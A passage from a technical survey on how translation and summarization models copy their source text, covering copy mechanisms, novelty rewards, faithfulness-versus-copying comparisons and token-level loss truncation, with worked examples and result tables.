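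A model could still copy a few words and have its output identified as the right language. In early experiments, the language identifier often failed to detect such mixtures. WALAR therefore uses a second tool to find passages in another language and removes them before calculating the word match, so copied words no longer count toward it.

WALAR raised the average BLEU of LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual language model, from 17.27 to 19.49 over 1,414 language directions. The average score Gemini 3 Flash gave the model's translations rose from 57.25 to 67.03. This is better evidence of improvement than a higher MetricX score would be, because Gemini was not part of the reward. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 13.75 to 14.25 BLEU.

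When reference translations are available, including BLEU in the training reward can prevent copying. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, found that training on COMET alone, or on its reference-free version alone, raised the score used as the reward while BLEU fell rapidly. They attribute this to vague paraphrases and copied source words, but don't give separate figures for the two. When the reward was the sum of BLEU and COMET, both scores improved during training. Although BLEU rewards copying in simplification, it penalizes copying in translation because an untranslated German sentence, for example, shares almost no words with its English reference.

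## News summarization: copy mechanisms, a reward for new phrases, and accuracy

A news summary made entirely of copied sentences can be accurate and useful, whereas a translation that repeats its source is almost always a failure. Researchers added a copying component to summarization models because the models got names and rare words wrong. The new models copied nearly everything, and Kryściński and colleagues tried to reduce this with a reward for new phrases. But summaries with more new wording tend to contain more errors, and several recent methods make language models copy more.

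### Copying names and rare words

An ordinary decoder writes a placeholder for "unknown word" when a name is outside its vocabulary, and it often replaces rare words that are in its vocabulary with more common ones. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) gives an example from a CNN article about Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidential election. According to the article, his administration expects to be able to "thwart criminals". An ordinary encoder-decoder wrote two placeholders instead of his name and wrote that his administration was confident it could destabilize Nigeria's economy.

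CopyNet, the model of Gu and colleagues, gives every word in the vocabulary a score for being generated and every position in the source a score for being copied. It then converts all these scores into probabilities together:

P(y) = [ exp(g(y)) + Σ exp(c(xⱼ)) ] / Z

where g(y) is the score for generating the word y, the sum covers the source positions j at which y occurs, c(xⱼ) is the score for copying from position j, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. (A word outside the vocabulary has only the copying part.) Generating and copying therefore compete directly, and a higher copying score for one word lowers the probability of all the others.

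After copying a word, CopyNet also feeds the encoder's vector for that word back into the decoder. The vector carries information about the word's position, which makes it easy to copy the next source word. This lets CopyNet reproduce a name made up of several unknown words, but it also makes long passages easy to copy.

Gu and colleagues trained CopyNet on 2.4 million short Chinese news items with summaries and tested it on 725 others. Working with whole words, it reached a ROUGE-1 of 35.0, against 26.8 for a word-based encoder-decoder with attention and a vocabulary five times as large. Most words in CopyNet's summaries were copied, but the text was usually fluent. A separate test on short dialogues gives clearer evidence about names. When the names and other details in the test had never occurred in training, CopyNet gave exactly the expected reply 50.5% of the time, against 13.5% for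 the model without copying. The gap was smaller when they could have occurred in training (61.2% against 44.1%).

### The pointer-generator

See and colleagues used a simpler design, the pointer-generator. It reuses the attention weights as copying probabilities and mixes them with the ordinary vocabulary probabilities:

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × P_copy(w)

where P_copy(w) is the total attention on all the places where w occurs in the source. The model calculates p_gen, a number between 0 and 1, afresh at each step. This takes only 1,153 extra parameters in a model of 21.5 million.

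Suppose the decoder's next word should be "thwart". The vocabulary part gives "thwart" a probability of 0.02 and "destabilize" 0.10, while 70% of the attention is on "thwart" and none is on "destabilize", which doesn't occur in the article. At p_gen = 0.53, the probability of "thwart" is 0.53 × 0.02 + 0.47 × 0.70 = 0.34.

| p_gen | P("thwart") | P("destabilize") |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no copying) | 0.02 | 0.10 |
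| 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

The same arithmetic also lowers the probability of good new words. When p_gen is 0.17, a new word with a probability of 0.90 in the vocabulary distribution has a final probability of 0.15. Any source word with more than about 18% of the attention is then more probable, so greedy decoding will rarely choose a new word unless p_gen is well above 0.17 at that step.

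During training, the model's average p_gen rose from about 0.30 to 0.53, so by the end it was generating words rather than copying them about half the time. When it wrote summaries on its own, the average was only 0.17. See and colleagues attribute the difference to exposure bias, since in use the model has no reference summary to follow and relies on its own previous words, which are mostly copied.

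Boutkan (2019), in *Point-less*, suspects another cause: the network learns to copy early in training, and the part that generates words then stays undertrained. The low starting value of p_gen fits this explanation. Boutkan's proposed remedies include randomly switching off the copying component during training and penalizing its use.

The pointer-generator raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail from 31.33 to 36.44. Adding a penalty for attending to the same source words twice nearly eliminated repetition and raised the score to 39.53. But using the first three sentences of each article as the summary scores 40.34, and the model's summaries were not very different from such extracts. It copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, while the human summaries did so 1.3% of the time. Only 0.07% of the distinct words in its summaries were new, compared with 13.55% in the human ones.

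ROUGE does little to discourage copying. See and colleagues cite the human-written reference summary "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". They point out that "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be a valid alternative, but it scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

A sentence made of copied words can still be false. Before See and colleagues added the penalty on repeated attention, their model wrote that Buhari planned to fight corruption "in the northeast part of nigeria". They describe this summary as accurate, but the article mentions the northeast only in connection with violence, and the corruption it describes is national. The model had joined the start of one sentence to the end of another. Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019), in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, trace factual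 errors in pointer-generator summaries to this kind of wrong jump in attention.

### A reward for new phrases

Kryściński and colleagues rewarded their model directly for phrases that aren't in the article. Their reward starts from their novelty measure, applied to runs of three words:

novelty reward = novelty(3) × (length of output / length of reference)

Without the second factor, the length ratio, very short summaries would have an advantage. If the reference has 50 words, a five-word summary made entirely of new phrases has a novelty of 1, although it can hardly contain the article's main points. The length ratio reduces its reward to 0.1. The ratio has no upper limit, so the reward for a long summary could exceed 1, but summaries could not exceed 100 tokens, and an overlong summary also tends to have a lower ROUGE score.

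The total reward is

R = 0.9 × ROUGE-L + 0.1 × (novelty reward)

Training uses the self-critical method that Laban and colleagues later adapted for Keep it Simple. The likelihood loss remains, with a small weight of 0.0016.

This reward does not depend on whether a new phrase is true. The table shows the reward for outputs based on the expedition sentence, with "In 1883 the expedition had big problems" as the reference. All the outputs have seven words, as does the reference, so the length ratio is 1.

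| Output | ROUGE-L | Novelty reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1883 the expedition encountered substantial difficulties (exact copy) | 0.57 | 0 | 0.51 |
| In 1883 the expedition encountered no difficulties | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| In 1883 the expedition faced serious trouble | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| In 1883 the Harwood expedition encountered difficulties | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| In 1883 the expedition had big problems (reference) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

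The name Harwood does not appear in the source, yet the output with this invented name gets a higher reward than the good paraphrase. Inserting one word into copied text creates three new three-word sequences, and dropping "substantial" creates a fourth. Three years later, in Keep it Simple, Laban and colleagues prevented this particular exploit by setting the reward to zero for any output containing a name that is not in the source.

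Kryściński and colleagues had a weaker safeguard. For the likelihood part of the training, they specified which reference words the model should copy: names, numbers and words outside the vocabulary, if they occur in the article. This teaches the model to take names from the article, but doesn't ensure that it picks the right one. If the model attaches one police officer's name to another officer's actions, the resulting wording also counts as new phrases.

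They also added a separate language model, trained beforehand on the human summaries, to help the decoder with wording. The usual decoder has to both find the relevant content in the article and put it into words. At each step, a gate controls how much of the language model's internal state is used to calculate the vocabulary probabilities. Since the language model has no access to the article, it does not favor the article's words.

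### What the novelty reward changed

The next table shows the effect of each addition separately. Its figures come from a validation set with names replaced by placeholders, except those for the human summaries, which come from the test set.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | New words | New three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 39.21 | 2.47% | 25.35% |
| Likelihood, random words inserted afterwards | 38.62 | 3.12% | 26.45% |
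| Likelihood, with language model | 39.43 | 3.36% | 26.06% |
| ROUGE reward | 41.02 | 2.20% | 24.16% |
| ROUGE reward, with language model | 41.06 | 2.06% | 19.78% |
| ROUGE and novelty reward | 40.61 | 3.19% | 39.90% |
| ROUGE and novelty reward, with language model | 40.72 | 3.49% | 37.31% |
| Human summaries | – | 14.40% | 71.63% |

Training on ROUGE alone made the model copy slightly more, and much more when it had the language model. Adding a novelty reward with a weight of only 0.1 reversed the increase and lowered ROUGE-1 by less than half a point. The language model made little difference once the novelty reward was added.

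The gain is mostly in new combinations of words from the article. One new word can create at most three new three-word runs, so the 3.49% of words that are new can account for only about 10 of the 37 percentage points. The rest must come from deleting words and joining fragments, as when "The very old ship slowly departed" becomes "The ship departed". Such editing is useful in a summary, but it is also how the pointer-generator wrongly placed corruption in the northeast.

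The row with random words shows that novelty and ROUGE together can barely distinguish a few random words from light paraphrasing. Scattering such words through the plain model's output raised the share of new words by about a quarter and lowered ROUGE-1 by only 0.59.

On the ordinary version of CNN/Daily Mail, 30.46% of the three-word runs in the full model's summaries were new, compared with 6.03% for the pointer-generator and 70.32% for people. The reward explains only part of the full model's lead over the pointer-generator, since the plain likelihood model in the table above had 25%, probably because its training restricted copying largely to names and numbers.

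Five people rated 100 summaries on a scale from 1 to 10. The new model scored 6.35 for readability, below the pointer-generator's 6.76. It scored 6.63 for relevance, which Kryściński and colleagues describe as matching the older systems. They did not ask the raters whether the summaries were correct, and a summary with an invented name can be just as readable as one without.

One of their published summaries shows some of the drawbacks. In it, a police officer "survived with a bullet wound a boston hospital", and two of the three sentences begin with the label "new:". The model probably learned this label from CNN's summaries. If the article doesn't contain the label, each use creates new phrases without rewording anything.

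### Comparing accuracy at the same level of copying

Rewarding a model for new phrases may lead it to make more mistakes, because it copies less. *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors became more frequent as models wrote more abstractive sentences. For the same reason, a method reported to make summaries more accurate may do so only by making the model copy more.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, devised a test for this. They used the datasets Gigaword, in which a model writes a headline from an article's first sentence, and Wikihow, in which it summarizes a paragraph of instructions in one sentence. They avoided CNN/Daily Mail because its summaries copy too much, and XSum because almost 77% of its reference summaries contain information that isn't in the article.

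The researchers split each training set into four parts according to the share of words that each reference summary copied from its article. They then trained BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder, on each part separately. For 200 articles, three crowd workers judged whether each model's summary was faithful, meaning that the article supported everything in it. The curve of faithfulness against copying for these four models shows how faithful a system can become just by changing how much it copies. A new method is progress only if its summaries are more faithful than the curve predicts for the same amount of copying.

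The table gives the share of copied words (coverage) and the share of "faithful" judgements, both in percent. The distances from the curve assume straight lines between the four models. (For Wikihow, the paper appears to print the two columns for these models the wrong way round. Swapping them makes the numbers agree with its conclusions.)

| System | Gigaword: copied | Faithful | Against curve | Wikihow: copied | Faithful | Against curve |
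|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on least copied quarter | 50.3 | 71.8 | – | 67.8 | 81.3 | – |
| Second quarter | 60.6 | 79.5 | – | 76.2 | 85.3 | – |
| Third quarter | 73.6 | 86.7 | – | 80.4 | 87.6 | – |
| Trained on most copied quarter | 86.9 | 89.2 | – | 91.1 | 90.2 | – |
| Trained on all data | 76.1 | 83.3 | −3.8 | 82.8 | 86.9 | −1.2 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | −0.6 | 84.9 | 87.8 | −0.9 |
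| DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 | −1.2 | 84.2 | 88.8 | +0.3 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | +2.5 | 78.7 | 87.8 | +1.2 |

Loss truncation drops high-loss examples from training, and DAE trains only on the reference words that an automatic checker accepts as factual. Both methods made summaries more faithful than those of the usual baseline, a model trained on all the data, but they also increased copying. Loss truncation stayed below the curve on both datasets, and DAE rose above it only on Wikihow. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the improvements came mainly from copying.

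The curve partly confirms the objection. On Gigaword, faithfulness fell 17 points from the most copied quarter to the least copied one, but most of that loss occurs where copying is already low. Reducing copied words from 87% to 74% lowered faithfulness by only 2.5 points, while the next 13 points of reduction lowered it by seven. Part of the slope may also come from the data. References with many new words probably include more claims that the article doesn't support, and a model trained on them would learn to add such claims.

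The model trained on the third quarter of the data copied slightly less than the one trained on all the data, but it was more faithful. A model that copies less is therefore not always less accurate.

Ladhak and colleagues then checked how much better a system could do by choosing among existing summaries. For each article, they used human judgements to find the most faithful of the four models' summaries, then picked the one among these that copied least. The chosen summaries had a faithfulness of 98.0% on Gigaword, with only 63.6% of the words copied. So for nearly every article, at least one model had written a faithful summary, and often it was not the one that copied most.

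Their selector is meant to make this choice automatically. For each article, it scores the four models' summaries with FactCC, a classifier that predicts whether a text supports a claim. Ladhak and colleagues had first trained FactCC further on their own human judgements, always testing it on articles left out of that training. The selector discards summaries that score below a threshold and returns the remaining summary with the fewest copied words. A stricter threshold gives more faithful summaries with more copying.

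On Gigaword, the selector's copying rate was 11.5 points lower than that of the model trained on all the data, and its summaries were still slightly more faithful. In one example about staying hydrated, the other systems wrote "Drink plenty of water", while the selector chose a summary with "fluids". "Fluids" suits the article better because the article also recommends other drinks.

The selector's lead over the curve is fairly small. With 200 articles, each faithfulness score varies randomly by roughly one to two points, so a lead of 1.2 or even 2.5 could be partly luck, and DAE's 0.3 is well within that variation. The method also needs several models that copy to different degrees, which requires sufficiently varied training data.

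### How much language models copy

Prompted language models copy much less than the pointer-generator did. In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) compared human summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles with summaries by nine language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. People wrote the human summaries for an earlier study, to replace the dataset's original ones, which are of doubtful quality. Wang and colleagues also trained BART on summaries by language models.

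| Summaries | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.81 | 2.07 |
| Nine language models, average | 0.83 | 2.70 |
| BART, trained on those nine models' summaries | 0.95 | 9.32 |
| BART, trained on a less varied set of model summaries | 0.96 | 14.54 |

The language models copied nearly as little as the human writers. BART copied far more than the models that had supplied its training data. The average word in its summaries belonged to a copied run of about nine words, compared with three in theirs. BART's pretraining probably contributes to this, as mBART's did in translation. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on summaries from several models helps because the same content appears in different wordings, which makes copying less useful.

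The BART figures are averages over five ways of ranking the training summaries by quality. Ranking them by ROUGE led to the most copying, with a density of 16.34 even on the more varied set.

Small summarizers trained on different data can differ just as widely in how much they copy. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, ran four of them on the same 100 XSum articles. On a measure that rises as copying falls, some scored 0.12 to 0.26 and the others 0.96 to 1.77. The low-scoring models seem, from their names, to have been trained on CNN/Daily Mail.

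Language models copy more than experts do when writing one-sentence summaries of research papers. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five open models, including Llama 4 and Qwen3, summarize more than 35,000 abstracts of mostly biomedical papers. Between 33% and 40% of the words in the models' summaries were new, compared with 46% in researchers' summaries.

This copying may be a fault, because such a summary should be easier to read than the abstract. The researchers' summaries were slightly easier, with a Flesch-Kincaid grade level (FKGL) of 15.3 against 16.2 for the abstracts, but the models' summaries were harder, at 18.1 to 23.8. Lyu and Ke suspect that the models rely too much on technical terms, though the models' sentences were also longer than the researchers'.

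### Making models copy more

Other researchers want language models to copy more, since a copied statement is easy to check and less likely to be invented. *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) encourages copying during decoding, without any training. Whenever a possible next token would complete a pair of tokens from the article, the program adds a constant α to the token's raw score, which the model converts into a probability. Thompson and Post do the opposite in paraphrasing, where they penalize copied runs.

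For Llama 3.1 8B, they set α to 3, which multiplies the odds of such a token by about 20. Suppose the summary so far ends with "expedition", and the model gives "faced" a probability of 0.40 and the article's word, "encountered", 0.05. The bonus raises "encountered" to 0.51 and lowers "faced" to 0.20. The program does not apply the bonus when the model is about to end the summary, because the bonus could make the text run on.

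Human raters found the summaries significantly more faithful with the bonus and no less readable. But the evaluation compared the same model with and without the bonus. This does not show, by the standard of Ladhak and colleagues, whether the method is better than any other way of copying more.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, trained models to copy when they answer questions about a given passage. They had noticed that, of six models answering the same 839 questions, those that copied more made fewer unsupported statements. They first tried to increase copying through prompts alone. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Faithfulness is the average score from two automatic checkers. Perplexity, used here to measure fluency, is lower when the text is more predictable to a language model.

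| Prompt | Faithfulness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with citations | 60.5 | 18.8 |
| Attributed answer | 77.6 | 26.8 |
| Relevant sentences copied and put in order | 87.7 | 47.3 |
| The same, with short linking phrases | 89.3 | 52.8 |
| Answer revised until it copies enough | 87.3 | 21.0 |

Copying whole sentences made the answers much less fluent, and linking phrases did not help this model. Repeated revision kept nearly all of the gain in faithfulness with almost no loss of fluency. The gain may be somewhat inflated, since Ladhak and colleagues found that scores from three other automatic checkers rose with the amount of copying.

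Long and colleagues then used answers of this kind as the preferred examples in direct preference optimization. They used 365 questions with passages, each of which yielded about five pairs of a better and a worse answer. They tested the result on FaithEval, where the passages contradict well-known facts and the correct answer is the one the passage gives. Llama-3-8B reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method, which used 18,000 training examples.

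Copying may not fully explain this. When the right answer to a training question was known, Long and colleagues added it to the best copied response and added wrong answers to the others, so the model could also have learned directly to give the passage's answer. After the training, average accuracy rose from 84.5% to 94.4% on two harder sets of questions whose passages were true.

Some products are designed to copy nearly all of their output. *EvidenT* (2026) describes an assistant for companies that filters out unsupported text and keeps answers almost entirely verbatim, so even most ten-word sequences appear in the cited documents. Such an assistant is only as reliable as those documents. Long and colleagues likewise warn that their method can reproduce errors and biases in the source, and a model has to repeat false statements to score well on FaithEval.

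## Choosing which words of the reference count in the loss

Kryściński and colleagues made a summarizer copy less by rewarding new phrases. A simpler approach keeps ordinary likelihood training but leaves some words of each reference out of the loss. The model still receives those words as context for the next one, but it is not trained to predict them. For news summaries, Song and colleagues chose which words to leave out by whether they occur in the source, and Goyal and colleagues by how well the model already predicted them. Both methods changed how much the models copied, but there is much less evidence about their effect on factual errors.

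### Separating copied words from new ones

Song and colleagues used pairs from Gigaword and Newsroom in which the source is an article's first sentence and the reference is its headline. In one pair, the source reports that a toddler abducted in Pennsylvania "has been found dead", and the headline is "Missing Pennsylvania toddler found dead". Four of the headline's five words are "seen", meaning they occur in the source, and "Missing" is "unseen".

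Their model is a single decoder-only network that reads the source and writes the headline, with no copy mechanism. It starts from the parameters of BERT, a network pretrained to fill in missing words. During training, the researchers hide some of the headline's words, and the network predicts each one from the source and the earlier part of the headline. Only the hidden words count in the loss, so the researchers could train the model on seen words alone or add unseen words in different amounts.

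Leaving some of the seen words out of the loss has, on average, the same effect as the edit-weighted loss for grammar correction. For example, training on all the unseen words and a quarter of the seen ones is like giving unseen words four times the weight of seen ones. The table applies this to the expedition example, in which editors keep "substantial" 40% of the time and choose each of six replacements 10% of the time. It assumes that they keep the date "1883" 99% of the time.

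| Words in the loss | "substantial" | Each replacement | "1883" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen words only | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All words | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| All unseen words, half of the seen words | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| All unseen words, a fifth of the seen words | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

Greedy decoding replaces "substantial" once training includes fewer than a quarter of the seen words. The date is hardly affected, because editors almost never change it.

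The next table shows what happened in practice. The copy rates are for single words, except in the third column.

| Words in the loss | Gigaword: copy rate | Four-word runs | ROUGE-2 | Newsroom: copy rate | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen words only | 98.9% | 20.3% | 14.51 | 99.2% | 21.51 |
| With some unseen words | 86.7% | 16.1% | 19.37 | 92.3% | 23.93 |
| With a larger share of unseen words | 81.0% | 13.2% | 20.00 | 87.8% | 23.90 |
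| With the largest share of unseen words | 74.0% | 10.6% | 19.20 | 82.2% | 22.97 |

The model trained only on seen words produced almost no other words, although it could choose any of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary. Song and colleagues attribute the remaining 1% to differences in how programs split text into words.

ROUGE-2 was highest when the training words were close to the natural mix of about two seen words to one unseen, but it varied little near that mix. On Gigaword, lowering the copy rate from 87% to 74% changed the score by less than a point, so a publisher could choose a copy rate in this range with little effect on ROUGE.

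All these models copied more than people do. Even the one with the largest share of unseen words had a copy rate of 74% on Gigaword, compared with about 67% for the human headlines. Beam search, which favours copies, probably accounts for part of the difference.

Song and colleagues also trained four versions that predicted some words of the source sentence as well. This hardly affected copying, but it raised ROUGE-2 by 0.1 to 0.7 points. The best of these versions on Gigaword scored 20.37, with a copy rate of 80.6%.

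### Copied words in the wrong order

Even with a copy rate of 99%, only a fifth of the four-word sequences in the model's Gigaword headlines occur in the source, so it mostly picked out words and joined them rather than copying whole phrases. Like the pointer-generator, it could therefore write something false without adding a word that was not in the source.

In one example, a panel of experts says that German economic growth "will grind to a halt next year". A model trained without unseen words wrote "german experts to grind to halt next year". Every word is in the source, but the subject is wrongly the experts instead of growth. The more abstractive model wrote "experts say german growth will grind to a halt next year", which is correct and adds only the word "say".

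Human ratings fit this example. Five crowd workers each rated the headlines for 200 Gigaword sentences on a scale of 1 to 5. The two models in the table are the ones that also predicted source words.

| Headlines | Copy rate | Informative | Grammatical | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | About 67% | 2.801 | 2.831 | 2.778 |
| Pointer-generator | – | 2.768 | 2.697 | 2.678 |
| Model trained without unseen words | 98.6% | 2.846 | 2.817 | 2.785 |
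| Model trained with unseen words | 80.6% | 2.843 | 2.855 | 2.865 |

Raters scored the more abstractive model slightly higher for truthfulness, so there is no sign that its new words introduced errors. But the test was not very sensitive. Truthfulness scores for the four sets of headlines differ by less than 0.2 points, and even headlines written by people received only 2.83 for grammar. Human headlines may also have lost points for truthfulness because they can contain details missing from the first sentence, such as the year 2009 in the headline about the German economy. Raters did not assess the version with a copy rate of 74%.

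Copying may help a little when a model is used on a new kind of text. Song and colleagues trained an extractive and an abstractive model on Gigaword and tested them on Newsroom. Compared with models trained on Newsroom itself, ROUGE-1 was 3.8 points lower for the extractive model and 5.0 points lower for the abstractive one. The abstractive model still scored higher, 40.89 against 39.44.

### How copying changes during fine-tuning

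Song and colleagues fixed the mix of words before training began. Goyal and colleagues first studied when a model learns to copy and when it learns to stop copying. They fine-tuned two pretrained encoder-decoders, BART and PEGASUS. PEGASUS had been pretrained to write sentences removed from a document. At ten points in the training, they had each model summarize the same 800 articles and counted how many of the summaries' n-grams, from one to four words long, also appeared in the article.

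They used XSum, CNN/Daily Mail and MediaSum, which pairs transcripts of media interviews with summaries. Katwe and colleagues sampled 50 documents from each of the first two and found that 39% of the content in XSum references was new, compared with 17% in CNN/Daily Mail. MediaSum's degree of copying is closer to CNN/Daily Mail's.

At the start of fine-tuning, both models copied heavily on every dataset, presumably because of their pretraining. *Simplify-This* (Cohen, Bul and colleagues, 2026) found that encoder-decoders for text simplification also tended to copy their input when they were only prompted, while fine-tuned ones simplified sentence structure more.

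Copying then decreased, but not equally far:

| Dataset | Course of copying during fine-tuning | Reached the references' level? |
|---|---|---|
| XSum | Levelled off after about 10% of training for BART and 30% for PEGASUS | Yes |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Levelled off after about 30% for BART and 60% for PEGASUS | No, stayed well above it |
| MediaSum | Kept falling slowly for BART | No |

The models had to change their starting behaviour most on XSum, yet it was the only dataset on which they reached the target. BART's ROUGE-1 on XSum kept rising after its copying had levelled off, from 41.9 at 10% of training to 44.7 at the end. BART therefore learned early how much to copy, and took longer to learn to choose the right content.

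A further experiment suggests that pretraining isn't the main reason for the copying on CNN/Daily Mail and MediaSum. Goyal and colleagues took a BART model that wrote very abstractive summaries after fine-tuning on XSum, and trained it further on one of these two datasets. After a small number of steps, it copied about as much as the ordinary model, so the new training data and the decoding procedure were together enough to bring the copying back.

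Language models also learn to copy before they learn more difficult skills during pretraining. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, pretrained a decoder-only model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages and regularly tested how it translated single words. The share of outputs that wrongly copied the source word or a word from the prompt's examples rose to 56.3% early in training, then declined as the model learned to translate.

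### Learning new wording without using it

To find out why the models kept copying, Goyal and colleagues drew 1,000 training examples from each dataset and compared the quarter whose references shared the most word pairs with the article to the quarter whose references shared the fewest. They measured the probabilities that BART gave to the words of these references at different points in training.

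On XSum, BART gave similar probabilities to the high-overlap and low-overlap quarters of the references. On CNN/Daily Mail and MediaSum, it gave much higher probabilities to the high-overlap quarter. Its probabilities for the low-overlap quarter rose steadily throughout training, but its summaries did not become correspondingly more abstractive.

The loss can fall while the output stays the same, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable word. Suppose that early in training, a model gives "substantial" a probability of 0.70 and "big" 0.10, and that later it gives them 0.50 and 0.25. If the reference word is "big", the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.39, but greedy decoding writes "substantial" both times. Exposure bias probably adds to the effect, since a model writing its own summary continues from words that are mostly copied.

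Goyal and colleagues interpret the gap as overfitting, meaning that the model fits the easy, high-overlap examples too closely at the expense of the rest. Overfitting may contribute, but a perfectly fitted model would probably show a gap too, since the next word of a copied phrase has few plausible alternatives. In XSum, even the references with the most overlap probably contain few long copied phrases, which would explain why the gap is so small there.

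Under either explanation, more training of the same kind is unlikely to help. A model can copy most of its inputs even after fine-tuning. *Confident but Wrong* (Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to correct English–Sinhala machine translations returned 71.5% of 200 literary translations unchanged, although all of them needed edits.

### Ignoring the words a model predicts easily

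Goyal and colleagues therefore changed the loss partway through training. They adapted loss truncation, which originally dropped whole examples, so that it drops individual words. To make summaries more abstractive, they trained BART for 8,000 steps, each on a batch of 16 examples:

1. For the first 3,000 steps, every reference word counts, as in ordinary training.
2. Throughout training, the program keeps track of the losses of the last 10,000 words and finds the threshold below which the lowest 20% fall.
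3. For the remaining 5,000 steps, words with a loss below the threshold do not count. The threshold keeps moving as the model changes.

They illustrate this with an article about the Milan goalkeeper Dida, who was cleared to play "after partially winning his appeal to UEFA against a two-match ban". The reference begins "Milan goalkeeper Dida is partially successful against a two-match UEFA ban". The table shows which words of the reference still counted in the loss at three later points in training.

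| Reference word | After 3,000 steps | After 5,000 steps | After 7,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | Counts | Ignored | Counts |
| goalkeeper | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Dida | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| partially | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| successful | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| against | Counts | Counts | Counts |

"Partially" and "against" occur in the article, so Song and colleagues would class them as seen. They still count in the loss here because the model gave them a low probability at that point in the sentence. "Milan" is also copied, but as the first word of the summary it is harder to predict than "goalkeeper", which continues the phrase. The method therefore mainly stops training the model to continue copied phrases and has less effect on where they begin.

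Ignoring these words makes a difference, even though a word with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01 to the loss, because many such words together balance the few examples in which the editor wrote something else. If P is the probability the model gives to the copied word, ordinary training raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − P in each example where the editor copied it, and lowers the score in proportion to P where the editor did not. Suppose the editor copied the word in 99 of 100 similar places, and P is 0.99. The 99 copies push the score up by 99 × 0.01 = 0.99, and the one exception pushes it down by the same amount.

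If the 99 copies no longer count, only the downward push is left, and P falls until the loss of a copy rises above the threshold and copies count again. With a threshold of 0.05, P would settle near 0.95. The copied word would still be by far the most likely at any one position, but the probability of continuing a copied phrase for 20 words would fall from 0.82 to 0.36. The threshold can also rise as the model becomes less certain about copied words, because the method always ignores the lowest fifth of recent losses. P then has to fall further before copies count again.

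The results are consistent with this. On both CNN/Daily Mail and MediaSum, copying dropped sharply once truncation began at step 3,000, then kept falling steadily. By the end, it was close to the level of the references, which neither ordinary BART nor the version first trained on XSum had reached.

The way the method treats names may be a drawback. The model predicted "Dida" with high confidence, so the name stopped counting in the loss, even though copying it was right. By contrast, Kryściński and colleagues had specifically trained their summarizer to copy names and numbers.

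### Ignoring the words a model finds hard

Loss truncation began as a way to reduce invented content. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) reports that 35% of 300 Gigaword headlines checked by hand contained facts missing from the source. One headline says a Microsoft software release happens on "Thursday", but the source gives no day. A model can lower its loss on such a headline only by learning to guess days, and it will then also guess them when it writes headlines.

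The headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. Kang and Hashimoto therefore dropped the examples with the highest losses, but only after first training the model normally, because early losses are a poor guide to an example's quality.

Goyal and colleagues applied the same idea to single words on XSum, whose references often contain unsupported information. After 5,000 ordinary steps, they trained BART for another 5,000 steps in which they left the half of the words with the highest losses out of the training loss. An automatic checker found fewer factual errors than in the summaries of ordinary BART, while copying and ROUGE stayed about the same. The improvement therefore did not come just from more copying, the problem that Ladhak and colleagues designed their faithfulness curve to detect.

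Dropping whole summaries with a high average loss did not reduce errors in this experiment. Goyal and colleagues suggest this is because a summary of 20 words may contain only three or four wrong ones. If four invented words have a loss of 3 each and the other 16 have a loss of 0.5, the average is 1.0. An accurate summary with a loss of 1.0 on every word has the same average, so no threshold on the average can separate them.

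Truncating word by word also makes mistakes. One XSum reference calls a rugby player "flanker Jack Lam" and says that his contract runs "until 2018". The article gives neither his first name nor the year, and truncation correctly dropped "Jack" and "2018". It also dropped "flank", the first token of "flanker", which the article does not support either, but it kept the second token, "er", because "er" is easy to predict after "flank". Since the method drops half of all words, it must also drop many that the article supports.

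Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested the assumption that unsupported content has a higher loss. They compared the losses of names, dates and numbers in the references after one pass through the training data. Those missing from the article had a higher average loss than the others on CNN/Daily Mail (1.84 against 1.45) but a lower one on XSum (0.95 against 1.35). Dropping whole high-loss examples on XSum reduced the share of summaries with an unsupported name, date or number only from 76.9% to 72.6%.

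The XSum result does not directly contradict that of Goyal and colleagues. Flores and Cohan started from a BART model already trained on XSum, so it had probably learned to predict much of the unsupported content before they measured the losses. Goyal and colleagues began truncating halfway through the first round of training, and they found that BART learns supported words earlier than unsupported ones. If this difference in timing explains the results, truncation has to start before the model has learned the unsupported words.

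### Factual errors in more abstractive summaries

On CNN/Daily Mail, Goyal and colleagues kept the high-loss words because these tend to be good new wording, but on XSum they ignored such words because there they tend to be inventions. The loss only measures how unexpected a word is, and both "successful" in the Dida summary and "2018" in the rugby summary were unexpected.

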